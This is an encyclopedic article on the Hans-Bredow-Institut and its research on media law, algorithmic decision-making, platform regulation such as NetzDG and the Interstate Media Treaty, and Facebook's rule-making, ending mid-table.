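# The Hans-Bredow-Institut in Hamburg and its research on platform, algorithm and AI governance

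## From broadcasting research to the internet: the institute from 1950 to 2019

The Leibniz Institute for Media Research | Hans-Bredow-Institut (HBI) is a non-profit research institute in Hamburg that studies public communication through media and the law that governs it. Communication researchers and lawyers work there together, and computer science is now becoming a third discipline. Most of its funding is public. The institute first studied radio and television. Today its researchers spend much of their time on social networks, search engines and AI systems, and on what legislators should do about them.

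The public broadcaster Nordwestdeutscher Rundfunk (NWDR) and Universität Hamburg founded the institute on 30 May 1950 as a legally independent foundation. They wanted academic research into the problems of radio and the new medium of television, according to a 2024 opinion by the Wissenschaftsrat, the council that advises Germany's federal and state governments on science (*Stellungnahme zum Antrag auf strategische Erweiterung des Leibniz-Instituts für Medienforschung*). The institute is named after Hans Bredow, the Weimar Republic's state secretary for broadcasting, who left office on the day the Nazis took power and helped to build up public broadcasting after the war. The institute's own account, *The Institute Introduces Itself*, also describes a political motive for its founding, which was that in the postwar years it became clear that media were too important to go without an independent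 research institution.

The institute began with few resources, and its founders contributed mainly furniture, as the Hans-Bredow-Institut (2025) recalled on its 75th anniversary. *75 Jahre Medienforschung* (2025) reprints a passage in which Gerhard Maletzke, a former member of staff, remembered a whitewashed cellar room with a few shelves of mostly borrowed books. The institute's journal started in 1953 as *Rundfunk und Fernsehen*, was renamed *Medien & Kommunikationswissenschaft* in 2000 and went open access in 2021. Its editors accepted just under half of the 994 manuscripts they received between 2000 and 2024.

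Much of the early work served broadcasters directly. Staff helped NWDR set up its audience research, later analysed television programmes, and brought American empirical methods for studying audiences to Germany, according to the Hans-Bredow-Institut's *History of the Institute*. The institute published its first empirical study, on television in the lives of adults, in 1968. In the 1970s it researched news and local communication, and its study of *Sesame Street* drew much public interest. All of this work was about how people use media and are affected by them, and the institute only later took up the question of who should set the rules.

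Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, a legal scholar, took over the institute in 1979 and added legal research to its existing social science. Its previous leaders had been a historian, an educationalist and a sociologist. Germany admitted private broadcasters in the 1980s, and demand for the institute's advice grew, by its own account mainly because it could offer both disciplines at once. This is plausible, since whether a licensing rule protects diversity of opinion depends partly on its wording and partly on how stations and viewers behave under it.

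Computers and the internet became a research focus in the 1990s, and the institute replaced "Radio and Television" in its name with "Media Research". Since 1998 it has been led by a directorate that includes both lawyers and communication scholars. Hoffmann-Riem left at the end of 1999 to become a judge at the Federal Constitutional Court. From July 2001 the directorate consisted of the communication scholar Uwe Hasebrink, who stayed until 2021, and the lawyer Wolfgang Schulz, who still chairs it. Schulz also holds the UNESCO Chair on Freedom of Communication and Information at Universität Hamburg. Under them the institute moved easily into research on platforms, because it already defined its subject as public communication regardless of technology, and because search engines that rank news raise a concern about diversity that broadcasting lawyers had known for decades.

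### Regulated self-regulation

Much of the institute's later work on platforms draws on regulated self-regulation, an idea from its legal research. Under this approach, the state sets goals and a legal framework, and industry bodies write and apply the detailed rules. It lies between direct state regulation and industry self-regulation without oversight.

German youth protection in broadcasting and online media is the standard example. The Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrag, a treaty in force since 2003 between the Länder (Germany's 16 federal states, which hold the power to legislate on media), bans some content outright. It also requires providers to keep children below a certain age away from content that may harm their development, for instance through technical barriers or late broadcasting hours.

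The industry then sets up and funds its own body. Private television has the Freiwillige Selbstkontrolle Fernsehen (FSF), and online services have the Freiwillige Selbstkontrolle Multimedia-Diensteanbieter (FSM). Such a body has no special legal standing until it obtains official recognition. To do so, it has to show that its examiners are independent and competent, its funding is adequate, and it has proper criteria and procedures for its decisions.

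The Kommission für Jugendmedienschutz (KJM) supervises these bodies. Its members come from the state media authorities and from the federal and state authorities for youth protection. If a channel submits a film to the FSF and the FSF clears it for eight in the evening, but the KJM would have preferred ten, the KJM cannot simply replace the FSF's judgement with its own. It may act against the channel only if the FSF exceeded the discretion that the treaty allows it. This protection does not apply to content that the treaty bans outright. It is also the reason for providers to take part, since those that submit to a recognised body and follow its decisions gain legal certainty that outsiders lack.

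German scholars of administrative law, Hoffmann-Riem prominent among them, developed the idea of regulated self-regulation in the 1990s because they doubted that the state could steer complex industries by command. The institute's contribution was to apply the idea to media and compare cases. In *Regulated Self-Regulation as a Form of Modern Government* (2004), Schulz and his colleague Thorsten Held examined arrangements in media and telecommunications law and the conditions under which they work.

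The main objection is that the firms being judged pay for the body that judges them, and that the discretion rule limits the supervisor in the doubtful cases where a lenient body would do most damage. Defenders reply that the body risks its recognition if it is too lenient, and that the supervisor's reserve power disciplines it even when unused. They also argue that having officials decide film by film what a channel may show comes uncomfortably close to state control of broadcasting, a constitutional concern that carries more weight in Germany than elsewhere. The constitutional argument seems strong, but the first reply depends on the supervisor's willingness to use its power, which no treaty can guarantee.

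### Leibniz membership, money and control

Until 2018 Hamburg alone provided the institute's state funding. HBI then joined the Leibniz Association, a group of just under a hundred independent research institutes that the federal government and the Länder fund jointly because of their national importance. Admission took several steps (Hans-Bredow-Institut, 2019). The senate of the association assessed whether the institute fitted the association's strategy. The Wissenschaftsrat graded HBI's scientific quality and its structural relevance for German science "very good", and its importance beyond the region "excellent". On that basis the Joint Science Conference, in which the federal and state governments decide on such funding, approved the money on 13 April 2018. The association's general assembly voted the institute in that November, and membership began at the start of 2019.

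The federal government now pays half of the joint grant. Hamburg, as the host state, pays 37.5 per cent (HBI rounds it to 38), and the other Länder pay the rest.

To keep this funding, a Leibniz institute must undergo a review at least every seven years. Experts from outside the Leibniz institutes read a written account of its work, visit it and write a report, to which the institute may respond. The association's senate then recommends whether to continue the funding, and the governments decide. The experts visited HBI on 13 and 14 March 2024, and the senate adopted its statement on 26 November 2024. (The Hans-Bredow-Institut's *Funding for the HBI Continues* gives the year correctly once and misprints it as 2020 once.) The senate recommended continued funding, according to the Leibniz-Gemeinschaft's *Leibniz-Einrichtungen in München, Mannheim, Bremerhaven, Dortmund und Hamburg evaluiert*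 (2024). It found that HBI had successfully expanded from classical media law and journalism research into research on social media, and asked it to make its data available to outsiders.

The best figures for the institute's size come from the Wissenschaftsrat and cover 2023. HBI received about €2.05 million in joint federal and state grants and about €3.65 million from other sources, and spent about €5.5 million. At the end of the year it employed 39 researchers, 15 paid from core funds and 24 from outside grants and contracts for particular projects. Core funds also paid for 21 non-scientific staff.

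| Source of outside money | 2023 (€2.46 million) | 2020–2023 (€9.02 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 37.4% | 31.8% |
| German Research Foundation (DFG) | 21.8% | 20.3% |
| Leibniz Association | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Business | 7.9% | 7.1% |
| European Union | 4.4% | 21.1% |
| Länder | none listed | 0.6% |
| Others | 20.0% | 14.0% |

Business money thus came to about €190,000 in 2023 and €640,000 over the four years. This is modest for an institute that advises on the regulation of large companies, and it would be hard to argue that HBI depends financially on the industry it studies. The council complained instead that outside money roughly equalled the institutional budget and paid for some of the basic research, and that the load on administrators and researchers was heavy. Extra core funding from 2026 should ease this.

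HBI also depends on public bodies and has no endowment. According to the Hans-Bredow-Institut's *Organisation, Financing and History*, its supervisory board appoints the scientific directors for five-year terms and includes people from the federal and Hamburg governments, the broadcasters NDR and ZDF, and the media authority for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein. Broadcasters and regulators therefore help choose the leadership of an institute that studies broadcasting and its regulation. The current directors are Schulz; the communication scholar Judith Möller, who joined the board of directors in March 2025; and Kristina Hein, who runs the commercial side.

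### The Berlin institute and Google's money

Industry money is a larger question for HBI's partner in Berlin, the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG). Humboldt-Universität, the Berlin University of the Arts and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center founded HIIG in 2011. HIIG's *Research Report 2025* describes HBI's role in the founding as that of an "integrated co-operation partner". HBI is not one of the three founding members, whose representatives sit by right on the council of HIIG's parent foundation. Some accounts date the founding to 2012, probably because HIIG entered the commercial register only on 28 March of that year (HIIG, 2023).

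Schulz leads HBI and is one of several research directors at HIIG, and some other researchers also work at both institutes. The programmes divide roughly by subject. HBI keeps to media and public communication, with youth media use and journalism among its long-standing topics, while HIIG covers nearly everything digital, including start-ups, data in city government, AI in nursing, autonomous weapons and science communication. Schulz's double role matters most in platform law, which both institutes study.

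Google's money made HIIG possible. The company promised €4.5 million for the first three years, according to Associated Press' *Google to open research institute* (2011). DW, the German international broadcaster, noted that Google was in trouble in Germany at the time over Street View, pseudonyms and data protection. A second €4.5 million covered 2014 to 2016. HIIG's *Institut für Internet und Gesellschaft sichert langfristige Finanzierung* (2013) also mentions options up to 2019 for a further €2.25 million, and up to €2.25 million more to top up what the institute raised elsewhere. In May 2019, HIIG received another €4.5 million through GFI gGmbH, a Google subsidiary. HIIG's *Internet research in Germany supported by 4.5 Million* (2019) describes this as the concluding grant. By then, other funders covered about half of the annual budget. The announced sums add up to between €13.5 million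 and €18 million, depending on how much of the options Google paid.

HIIG's formal terms require every funder to accept that it has no influence on research or the choice of staff, that the institute publishes all results in whatever form it likes, and that funders have no claim to use them (HIIG, 2025). The research directors set the agenda and an international advisory board reviews it, according to HIIG's *Financing*. Google was nevertheless closely connected to the institute. Wieland Holfelder, who headed engineering at Google Germany, sat on HIIG's board of trustees in 2013, and HIIG's transparency report for 2024 still lists a representative of GFI on the council that supervises the parent foundation (HIIG, 2025). A supervisory seat does not necessarily give a funder influence over research, but it is in tension with a promise of strict separation.

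Critics have questioned Google's funding of HIIG since 2018. *Google's Academic Influence in Europe*, by the American watchdog Tech Transparency Project, estimated the payments at €9 million or more and described HIIG as one of several institutes that Google had helped create to surround itself with friendly academics. It cited as evidence more than 240 papers, many on issues that matter to Google's profits. But an institute for internet research would write about those issues whoever funded it, and counting papers by topic cannot show that anyone altered a conclusion. *How Big Tech Charms and Bullies European Politicians, Journalists and Academics*, by Nicolas Kayser-Bril, gave the figure as €13.8 million. It also reported the anger of Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard professor and critic of Google who spoke at HIIG in 2019. She said that she had learned of the funding only at the last minute,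 and called such gifts part of a "whitewashing intent".

*How Google quietly funds Europe’s leading tech policy institutes*, a *New Statesman* investigation by Clarke, Williams and Swindels (2021), reports a subtler charge. Researchers at institutes with such funding told the reporters that they felt no pressure to go easy on their benefactors, and Google pointed to its safeguards for independence. One anonymous researcher thought that companies simply pick academics who already agree with them. Tommaso Valletti, formerly the European Commission's chief competition economist, said the influence lay in "the kind of questions you ask yourself". HIIG's rules address the risk that a donor might suppress a finding or block an appointment. They do little about the influence Valletti describes, because researchers can choose questions that suit a donor without being asked to.

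Google remained the main institutional funder until 2023. HIIG (2025) announced €4 million from three German foundations: the Joachim Herz Stiftung, Stiftung Mercator and the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Demokratie. Schulz thanked them on the institute's behalf for stability and "the freedom to address new issues".

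## Algorithms and intermediaries as a problem for law, 2014 to 2020

When a social network's software picks the posts a user sees or refuses an upload, it steers behaviour much as a rule would. Researchers call this governance by algorithms, and they use governance of algorithms for the rules that people make for the design and use of such software. Musiani's *Governance by algorithms* (2013) used the first term in HIIG's journal, and Latzer and Just's *Governance by and of Algorithms on the Internet* (2020) paired the two. Wolfgang Schulz, who did not coin the terms, contributed a lawyer's account of how a rule in software differs from a rule in a statute.

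### Rules that enforce themselves

Schulz worked out this account with Kevin Dankert, a colleague at HBI. Their paper *'Governance by Things' as a challenge to regulation by law* (Schulz and Dankert, 2016) starts from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's argument, made in the 1990s, that software regulates people online by determining what they can do. Schulz and Dankert expected connected devices to bring the same effect into the physical world.

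Schulz and Dankert's simplest example is the seat belt. A statute tells drivers to buckle up and the police can fine those who don't, but a driver can still set off unbelted. The law relies on what they call "psychic compulsion". A smart car could make the breach impossible by not starting until the belt is fastened.

Interpretation is harder to build into a machine. Judges who apply a legal rule have to decide what it means for the facts in front of them, so its meaning shifts a little with society. Schulz and Dankert thought that people do this largely with tacit knowledge, which they cannot put into words and so cannot program. For example, criminal law does not prescribe whether a driver should hit one person or several when a crash is unavoidable. Courts decide afterwards whether the driver's choice was excusable, but the maker of a self-driving car has to choose beforehand.

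They also worried about who writes the code. Germany debated a national minimum wage for years before introducing one in 2015. The freelance platform Upwork introduced a worldwide minimum by changing its software so that some users could no longer enter a wage below four US dollars. This pushed some low-skilled workers out of the market, an effect no parliament had considered.

Automated blocking of Nazi symbols illustrates these points. German criminal law bans the public display of such symbols, with exceptions for purposes such as art, teaching and news reporting. Suppose a journalist posts footage of a far-right march in which a swastika is visible to a social network. If only the statute applies, the footage goes online, and a prosecutor who objects has to persuade a court, which would consider the footage's purpose and probably apply the exception. If the network runs a filter that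 recognises the symbol, the filter refuses the upload without anyone considering that purpose. The exception then takes effect only if engineers foresaw it and found a way for the software to detect reporting. The journalist cannot publish first and defend herself later, and she can appeal to a person only if the network or the legislature has provided for it.

Governance of algorithms starts at that last point, because a legislature can require notice, reasons and human review. Schulz and Dankert called this "second-order regulation", in which the rule stays in the code but the law sets limits for the people who write it. In their example, some drone manufacturers already programmed no-fly zones around airports, and a law could require all manufacturers to load maps that a public body maintains. They wanted such intervention only where important interests were at stake, as in health care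 or driving.

Schulz and Dankert held that algorithms always work from explicit knowledge, but systems that learn from examples now pick up patterns that nobody wrote down, and they handle context far better than the software of 2016 did. The claim that a machine cannot recognise an exception is therefore much weaker than it was. The points about disobedience and appeal still hold, because even a filter that recognised news reporting perfectly would leave the user no way to act first and argue afterwards.

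### The Council of Europe's experts

Schulz was already taking part in international standard-setting when the article appeared. The Council of Europe, the Strasbourg organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, had convened a committee of experts on internet intermediaries. The committee elected him chair at its first meeting in March 2016, according to the Council of Europe's record. Its thirteen members included academics and officials from Germany, Russia and Switzerland. Benjamin Wagner of the Vienna University of Economics and Business led work on a study of algorithms. Matthias Kettemann, then in Frankfurt and later at HBI, was responsible for a recommendation on intermediaries.

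The Council of Europe study *Algorithms and Human Rights* (2018) examines the effects of algorithms on fair trial, privacy, freedom of expression, freedom of assembly, effective remedy, non-discrimination, social rights and free elections. HBI's influence on the text is visible in one place, where the committee cites Schulz and Dankert for the view that tacit knowledge lets people notice when a rule should not apply to a case its wording covers.

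The committee also doubted that a human decision-maker is always a safeguard, because someone without time, context or skill may "rubber stamp" what the software proposes. Schulz and Polster (2018), in *Algorithmic decision making and human rights*, gave an example from research by Jędrzej Niklas of the London School of Economics. Polish authorities used a short questionnaire and a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the support they were offered. The program only made a suggestion, but officials followed it in the vast majority of cases.

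The committee thought publishing source code was unlikely to help, because companies treat their code as a secret, outsiders could use it to game the system, and Google changes its algorithm hundreds of times a year. It preferred that operators disclose selected facts, such as the variables used, the goal the system optimises and the average results. It advised states to begin with transparency and accountability and to hold back on direct regulation, because regulators did not yet know enough. It concluded more firmly that public bodies should assess the effects on human rights before they use algorithms in administration, and should answer for the decisions that follow. It also called for certification and audits, and opposed any general duty on intermediaries to monitor content automatically.

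The last point became a European standard almost at once. On 7 March 2018 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, in which the member governments sit, adopted *Recommendation CM/Rec(2018)2* (2018), which followed the experts' draft, according to IRIS Merlin's *Committee of Ministers*. The ministers said that states should not impose general monitoring and, in most cases, should obtain an order from a court or another independent authority before demanding that an intermediary restrict content. They warned that very short deadlines give companies a reason to take down lawful posts. The warning was awkward for Germany, whose Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) had just set deadlines for social networks to remove unlawful content, although such recommendations do not bind states.

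The study on algorithms took longer to have an effect. A new committee with a mandate to prepare a possible standard based on the study first met that same week, according to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe Committee of Experts on Human Rights Dimensions*. Two years later the ministers adopted the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1* (2020) on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems. The link between the study and the recommendation is well documented, but Schulz's own share in a text by thirteen people is hard to isolate. The ministers addressed biased algorithms again in April 2026, in a recommendation on online safety reported in Agence Europe's *Council of Europe advocates making users and creators of online content accountable*.

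### What data protection law can and cannot do

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Many people hoped it would rein in automated decision-making, meaning decisions about people that software makes or prepares. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, asked HBI's lawyers whether it would. In *Was bringt die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung für automatisierte Entscheidungssysteme?*, Dreyer and Schulz (2018) concluded that the regulation would help some individuals slightly and do almost nothing for groups.

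The central provision, Article 22, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone using personal data, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law permits it or if the person explicitly consents. The person can then usually demand that a human review the case, and can contest the outcome.

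Dreyer and Schulz thought the rule prohibited very few systems. It does not cover software that only prepares a decision, even if the clerk who signs always follows its advice. They also found it unclear when an output counts as a "decision", and what a company must disclose when the regulation requires it to explain the "logic involved".

A case in the foreword by the foundation's editors illustrates their argument about groups. Kyle Behm, an American student with bipolar disorder, applied for casual jobs in shops. He had excellent references, but several companies rejected him without an interview, and he learned from a friend that a psychological test in the online application had screened him out. Under the GDPR, an applicant like Behm might obtain an explanation of his own result that an average user could understand. But somebody would have to compare many applicants' results and examine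 how the developers built the test to discover that it disadvantages people with mental illness in general. The regulation gives neither the applicant nor an independent researcher a right to do that. The supervisory authorities have wide inspection powers, but their audits, too, serve to protect individual rights.

Some of the proposed remedies stay within the GDPR. Authorities could demand a risk assessment for all automated decision systems, including those outside Article 22, and industry codes of conduct with certification could fill in the details, an idea close to regulated self-regulation. *The GDPR and algorithmic decision-making*, an English summary published on Völkerrechtsblog in 2019, suggested more ambitious remedies beyond the GDPR. External experts could inspect systems in confidential proceedings, so that companies keep their secrets. Consumer and competition law could provide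 quicker enforcement, and media law could apply where a system shapes public opinion.

The Court of Justice of the EU has since widened the individual's rights considerably. In December 2023 it ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the score to banks. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision, but the court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. Dreyer and Schulz had been right that the word "decision" was unclear, but Article 22 covers more of the preparation of decisions than they had expected. A score that is only one factor among several may still fall outside Article 22.

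The second ruling, on Dun & Bradstreet Austria in February 2025, settled much of the dispute about the "logic involved". A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of how the agency had used her data to reach its result, and that a mathematical formula alone was not enough. If the agency claims trade secrecy, it must show the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had protected a credit agency's formula as a business secret in 2014. The new procedure resembles the confidential inspection that Dreyer and Schulz had proposed, but it serves a single claimant.

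Neither judgment gives anyone the right to test a scoring system for its effects on a whole group, so the study's main thesis still holds. The legislature has addressed the problem outside data protection law, as the study recommended. The AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, treats recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk uses and requires providers to examine their data for bias.

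In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the Commission was giving up a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states also seem to have been unconvinced. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to national delegations in February, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the first compromise no longer weakened Article 22. That draft is a negotiating position, and the European Parliament also has a say in the final text.

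### Search engines, social networks and public opinion

A credit score affects one person at a time, even if it disadvantages a group. Search engines and social networks, which HBI calls information intermediaries, raise the collective problem more directly because they select and rank other people's content for millions of users. The worry is that they influence opinion through the content they show, its order, and the comments from friends or strangers that appear with it.

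In 2016 and 2017 the HBI researchers Jan-Hinrik Schmidt, Lisa Merten, Uwe Hasebrink and two colleagues used group discussions and individual interviews to study how people kept informed and what part intermediaries played. Participants used Google, Facebook or WhatsApp as part of a wider mix in which journalistic media still mattered, and they discussed what they found with people they knew. These findings count against the idea that algorithms seal users off from all other sources. But a qualitative study cannot show how common such habits are, and people cannot reliably report what a ranking never showed them.

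The Länder legislated without waiting for firmer evidence. Their Interstate Media Treaty, in force since November 2020, applies to intermediaries that average more than a million monthly users in Germany. These must publish, in understandable language, the main criteria by which they select and rank content and how they weight them. They may not discriminate against journalistic offerings whose visibility they influence especially strongly. A search engine breaks this rule if it systematically pushes one newspaper down, contrary to its own published criteria and without an objective reason, or if the criteria themselves unfairly and systematically hinder certain outlets. The treaty does not require search engines to show users a diverse selection.

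HBI's involvement began when the broadcasting commission of the Länder asked Schulz and Winfried Kluth, a law professor in Halle, for an opinion on media convergence and its regulatory consequences, which they delivered in 2014. In 2016, a joint commission of the federal government and the Länder recommended transparency and non-discrimination duties for intermediaries. The opinion shows that the drafters sought HBI's analysis early, but not that any particular clause came from Hamburg, and competition lawyers had long applied similar ideas to dominant companies. Still, the treaty is a good example of second-order regulation, since it lets the company decide how to rank content but holds it to its own description of that ranking.

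An early test of enforcement concerned health information. In late 2020 Google began to display prominent boxes with material from the German health ministry's portal, which annoyed commercial health publishers. The media authority for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein opened proceedings under the new treaty. In February 2021 a Munich court stopped the arrangement under competition law, which worked faster in this case, as Dreyer and Schulz had suggested it might.

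The treaty is most vulnerable under EU law. Under the e-commerce directive, an online service is regulated mainly by the state where it is established, which for Google and Meta is Ireland. The European Commission raised this objection in 2020, before the treaty took effect. In November 2023 the Court of Justice held, in a case about an Austrian law on online platforms, that a member state may not impose general and abstract duties on a whole category of services based elsewhere in the EU. The Länder can reply that the directive leaves room for measures to protect media pluralism. That defence is plausible for the ban on discrimination against journalism but weaker for the transparency duties, since the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) now also requires platforms to explain their recommendation systems.

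Switzerland is outside the EU, so it did not face this conflict when it took up the same question. Its communications regulator, BAKOM, knew Schulz's work first-hand because one of its officials had sat on the committee he chaired in Strasbourg. In 2020 Schulz and Dreyer reported to BAKOM on the problems information intermediaries raise and on ways to govern them. BAKOM published its own report on intermediaries in 2021, and in October 2025 the Swiss government opened a consultation on a law for very large platforms and search engines. The draft would entitle users to an explanation and a complaints procedure when a platform removes their content, much as the DSA does.

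## Who sets the rules for online speech: from NetzDG to the Digital Services Act

Social networks in Germany have long had to remove unlawful posts once they know of them. Until 2017, no statute set out how quickly they had to act or how they should handle complaints, and the federal government relied on the companies to improve voluntarily. Evaluations of this voluntary approach produced different results. In a study for the Council of Europe, Matthias Kettemann of HBI cites a European Commission evaluation in which companies removed 70 per cent of the hate speech reported to them. Early in 2017, testers from jugendschutz.net, a German youth protection body, reported criminal posts as ordinary users. YouTube deleted 90 per cent of them, Facebook 39 per cent and Twitter 1 per cent.

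The governing coalition feared that hate and false news would influence that autumn's federal election. It passed the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) before the summer recess, against the advice of most experts at the parliamentary hearing.

### NetzDG and its critics

The act's main duties applied to social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany. It referred to a list of existing offences, including incitement to hatred, insult and defamation, and created no new speech offences. When a user complained about a post, the network had to delete it within 24 hours if it was evidently unlawful. For other unlawful posts, the deadline was generally seven days. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year had to report on them every six months. The Federal Office of Justice could fine individuals up to €5 million and companies up to €50 million for breaking the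 reporting duty or for systematic failures in handling complaints, but not for a single wrong decision about a post.

In *Regulating Intermediaries to Protect Privacy Online*, Schulz (2018) mainly criticised the incentives this design created. A network that left too many unlawful posts online risked a fine, but the act set no penalty for deleting lawful ones. Facebook said it was taking down 100,000 posts a month in Germany for defamation and hate speech alone. Schulz argued that at that volume, a rational company would delete doubtful posts just to save the cost of checking them. HIIG first published the article, and HBI reprinted it in *Probleme und Potenziale des NetzDG*, a reader by Schulz, Kettemann and Heldt (2019).

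He also doubted that companies could make the legal judgement at all. Suppose a user writes that a mayor is in the pocket of a property developer. This may be a harsh opinion about her politics or an allegation of bribery. The German constitution protects the opinion, but it protects the allegation much less, and not at all if the user knows it to be false. Courts disagree about such sentences, and a moderator has only a few days to decide, knows little about the town and cannot call witnesses.

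Other objections concerned the state's role. The Federal Office of Justice answers to the justice minister, which is uncomfortable because Germany's constitutional court insists that the media remain independent of government. The official reasons for the act began by citing the culture of political debate, and Schulz replied that it is not the state's job to police the civility of debate.

The act's defenders answered that it only made companies apply criminal law that already bound their users, and that a post can reach a large audience before a court reads the complaint. Schulz conceded that courts could not handle every dispute. Defenders could also point out that the act let networks pass difficult cases to a recognised self-regulatory body. Parliament took this option from the youth protection model, which critics had proposed adopting in full. No company had used the option by May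 2018. The Federal Office of Justice recognised the FSM, the industry's existing youth protection body, for this purpose in January 2020.

The evidence for and against over-removal is weak. In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed about 27 per cent of the posts that users reported under the act, Facebook 21 per cent and Twitter 11 per cent. Companies that deleted everything doubtful would probably have shown higher rates. Eifert, von Landenberg-Roberg and colleagues (2020), in *Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz in der Bewährung*, evaluated the act for the justice ministry and found no solid evidence of systematic over-removal. But a removal rate cannot show whether a company removed the right posts. A Leipzig team under the media lawyer Marc Liesching also stressed in 2021 that networks checked reported posts against their own rules first and made most of their deletions on that basis. The statutory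 count largely omitted those deletions. Facebook counted only 1,704 reported posts in the first half of 2018 because its special complaint form was hard to find, and the Federal Office of Justice fined it €2 million in 2019 for incomplete reporting. The figures reported under the act could therefore hardly have proved Schulz's prediction, and it remains unproven.

His argument from EU law fared better. The e-commerce directive requires a host to act "expeditiously" once it knows of illegal content, and Schulz thought fixed national deadlines defeated the purpose of a common rule. He also invoked the directive's rule on the state of establishment, which the European Commission later cited against the Interstate Media Treaty. In 2022 an administrative court in Cologne relied on the same rule in holding that Germany could not use a later amendment to NetzDG to make Google and Meta report suspected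 crimes to the federal police. The Court of Justice's 2023 judgment on Austria's platform law, which closely resembled NetzDG, also supported him. Schulz had already noted in 2018 that Russia had copied the German model.

### What filters get wrong

Early drafts of NetzDG would have required networks to stop deleted content from reappearing, which in practice means filtering uploads. Parliament dropped that requirement, but Schulz expected companies to turn to automated detection anyway.

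His example was a selfie that a Syrian refugee took with Angela Merkel. Right-wing groups spread it with the false claim that he was a terrorist. A filter that looked for the picture together with the word "terrorist" would delete the slander, but also the many posts exposing it. Software of that time failed at irony for the same reason, since it could detect the offending words or image but not how they were used. German constitutional law adds another difficulty. If a statement has several equally plausible meanings, a court must assume the one that free speech protects, but software that only looks for suspicious features doesn't apply this test.

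From this Schulz drew the unusual conclusion that whether a law pushing companies towards filters is proportionate depends on how well the filters can judge context. A duty that violated freedom of expression in 2018 could thus become lawful as the technology improves. *Roles and Responsibilities of Information Intermediaries* (Schulz, 2019) also develops this argument for misinformation. Better software has since weakened the part of his objection that depends on filters misjudging context, as well as his and Dankert's argument about exceptions. The mayor's case is harder, because a post alleging bribery usually doesn't show whether the allegation is true.

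The safeguards depend on the type of content. Automatic deletion is defensible for images of child sexual abuse, because no context could justify publishing them. For other content, Schulz wanted complaints specific enough to check, notice to the author, and procedures that return a dispute to the two people involved. In 2025, HIIG published a code of conduct for moderation by people and machines together. Its researchers had found that human oversight depends less on technical features than on whether the institution is accountable and gives its moderators real scope to intervene.

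### How Facebook made a rule

When social networks delete posts, they mostly do so under their own terms, so the people who write those terms have more influence over daily speech than most legislators. German courts disagreed about how strict the terms could be. Several held that Facebook could not delete lawful opinions, but in 2021 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that it may set stricter rules than the criminal law if it informs users and hears their side.

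In *Setting Rules for 2.7 Billion*, Kettemann and Schulz (2020) examined how Facebook develops its Community Standards, the network's rules on content. The institute ran and funded the project itself. Facebook gave Kettemann access to its Product Policy team, which writes the standards. He attended the team's meetings for a week in late August 2019 and joined others online that autumn. He also interviewed staff and read internal documents. The researchers followed fifteen rule changes in parallel and recorded 751 observations.

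A rule change began with what the team called signals, such as a complaint from moderators, a public controversy or new research. A coordinator then presented the problem at the Product Policy Forum, a meeting of about 30 people at headquarters and some 75 in offices around the world. A working group planned the research and decided which outsiders to consult. Facebook's researchers summarised the literature, while a Stakeholder Engagement team spoke to NGOs and academics, usually in private video calls. Senior management could comment. After rehearsing before the working group, the coordinator took the options back to the Forum, which adopted a new text or kept the old one. Facebook published the minutes. Staff then settled the final wording, trained the moderators and put the rule into force.

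Kettemann and Schulz concluded that Facebook was building its own legal order. Facebook team members appealed to consistency, simplicity for moderators and "voice", the company's word for free expression. Kettemann never heard them cite a specific human rights norm, not even those who had worked with human rights documents before. One employee admitted, "We are making rules up". Any legitimacy the rules had came mainly from the procedure used to make them. People who disliked a result might still accept it if the company had consulted widely and considered the objections.

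Facebook chose whom to consult. It returned to groups that had been useful before and asked them whom else to call, so the circle of advisers became more stable over time. Kettemann and Schulz thought that this favoured individual freedoms over social rights and Western views over others, although Facebook's team was aware of the second problem. In one meeting a participant asked, "Was Africa okay with this?" Facebook usually kept its advisers' names secret, so outsiders cannot check how balanced the group was.

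The study is the most detailed account of this process from the period, but it has considerable limits. Facebook reviewed the text before publication for confidential information. It asked for no deletions, but under the agreement HBI cannot show the notes to anyone who wants to repeat the analysis. Kettemann and Schulz call their work a snapshot that does not allow generalisation, and they could not establish when Mark Zuckerberg or Sheryl Sandberg intervened. They also never heard a commercial argument for or against a rule. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence about the influence of profit, since staff may have absorbed the company's interests or discussed them elsewhere. Staff may also have spoken more carefully because a professor of internet law was present.

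### Councils for platforms

If the companies choose their own advisers, an obvious remedy is to have someone else choose them. In a 2021 paper for the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, Kettemann and Martin Fertmann recommended platform councils, bodies of outsiders or users that advise on a platform's rules or decide how to apply them. There is a precedent in German broadcasting, where councils drawn from social groups supervise the public stations. Hans Bredow had proposed a council to represent the population in broadcasting decisions.

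Platform://Democracy, a 2022–2023 project, studied the idea across the world. HBI ran it with HIIG and the Department of Theory and Future of Law at the University of Innsbruck, and Kettemann belonged to all three. Stiftung Mercator funded it. More than thirty researchers worked in four regional "research clinics". According to the Hans-Bredow-Institut's *Platform Democracy*, Kettemann coordinated the clinic for Europe, Setu Upadhyay of HIIG the one for Asia, Anriette Esterhuysen of the Association for Progressive Communications the one for Africa, and Heidi Tworek of the University of British Columbia the one for the Americas. HBI published the results as Kettemann and Schulz (2023), *Platform://Democracy*, a collection of short papers that are mostly arguments and case studies rather than tests of one design against another.

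| Council | Who creates it | Task | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
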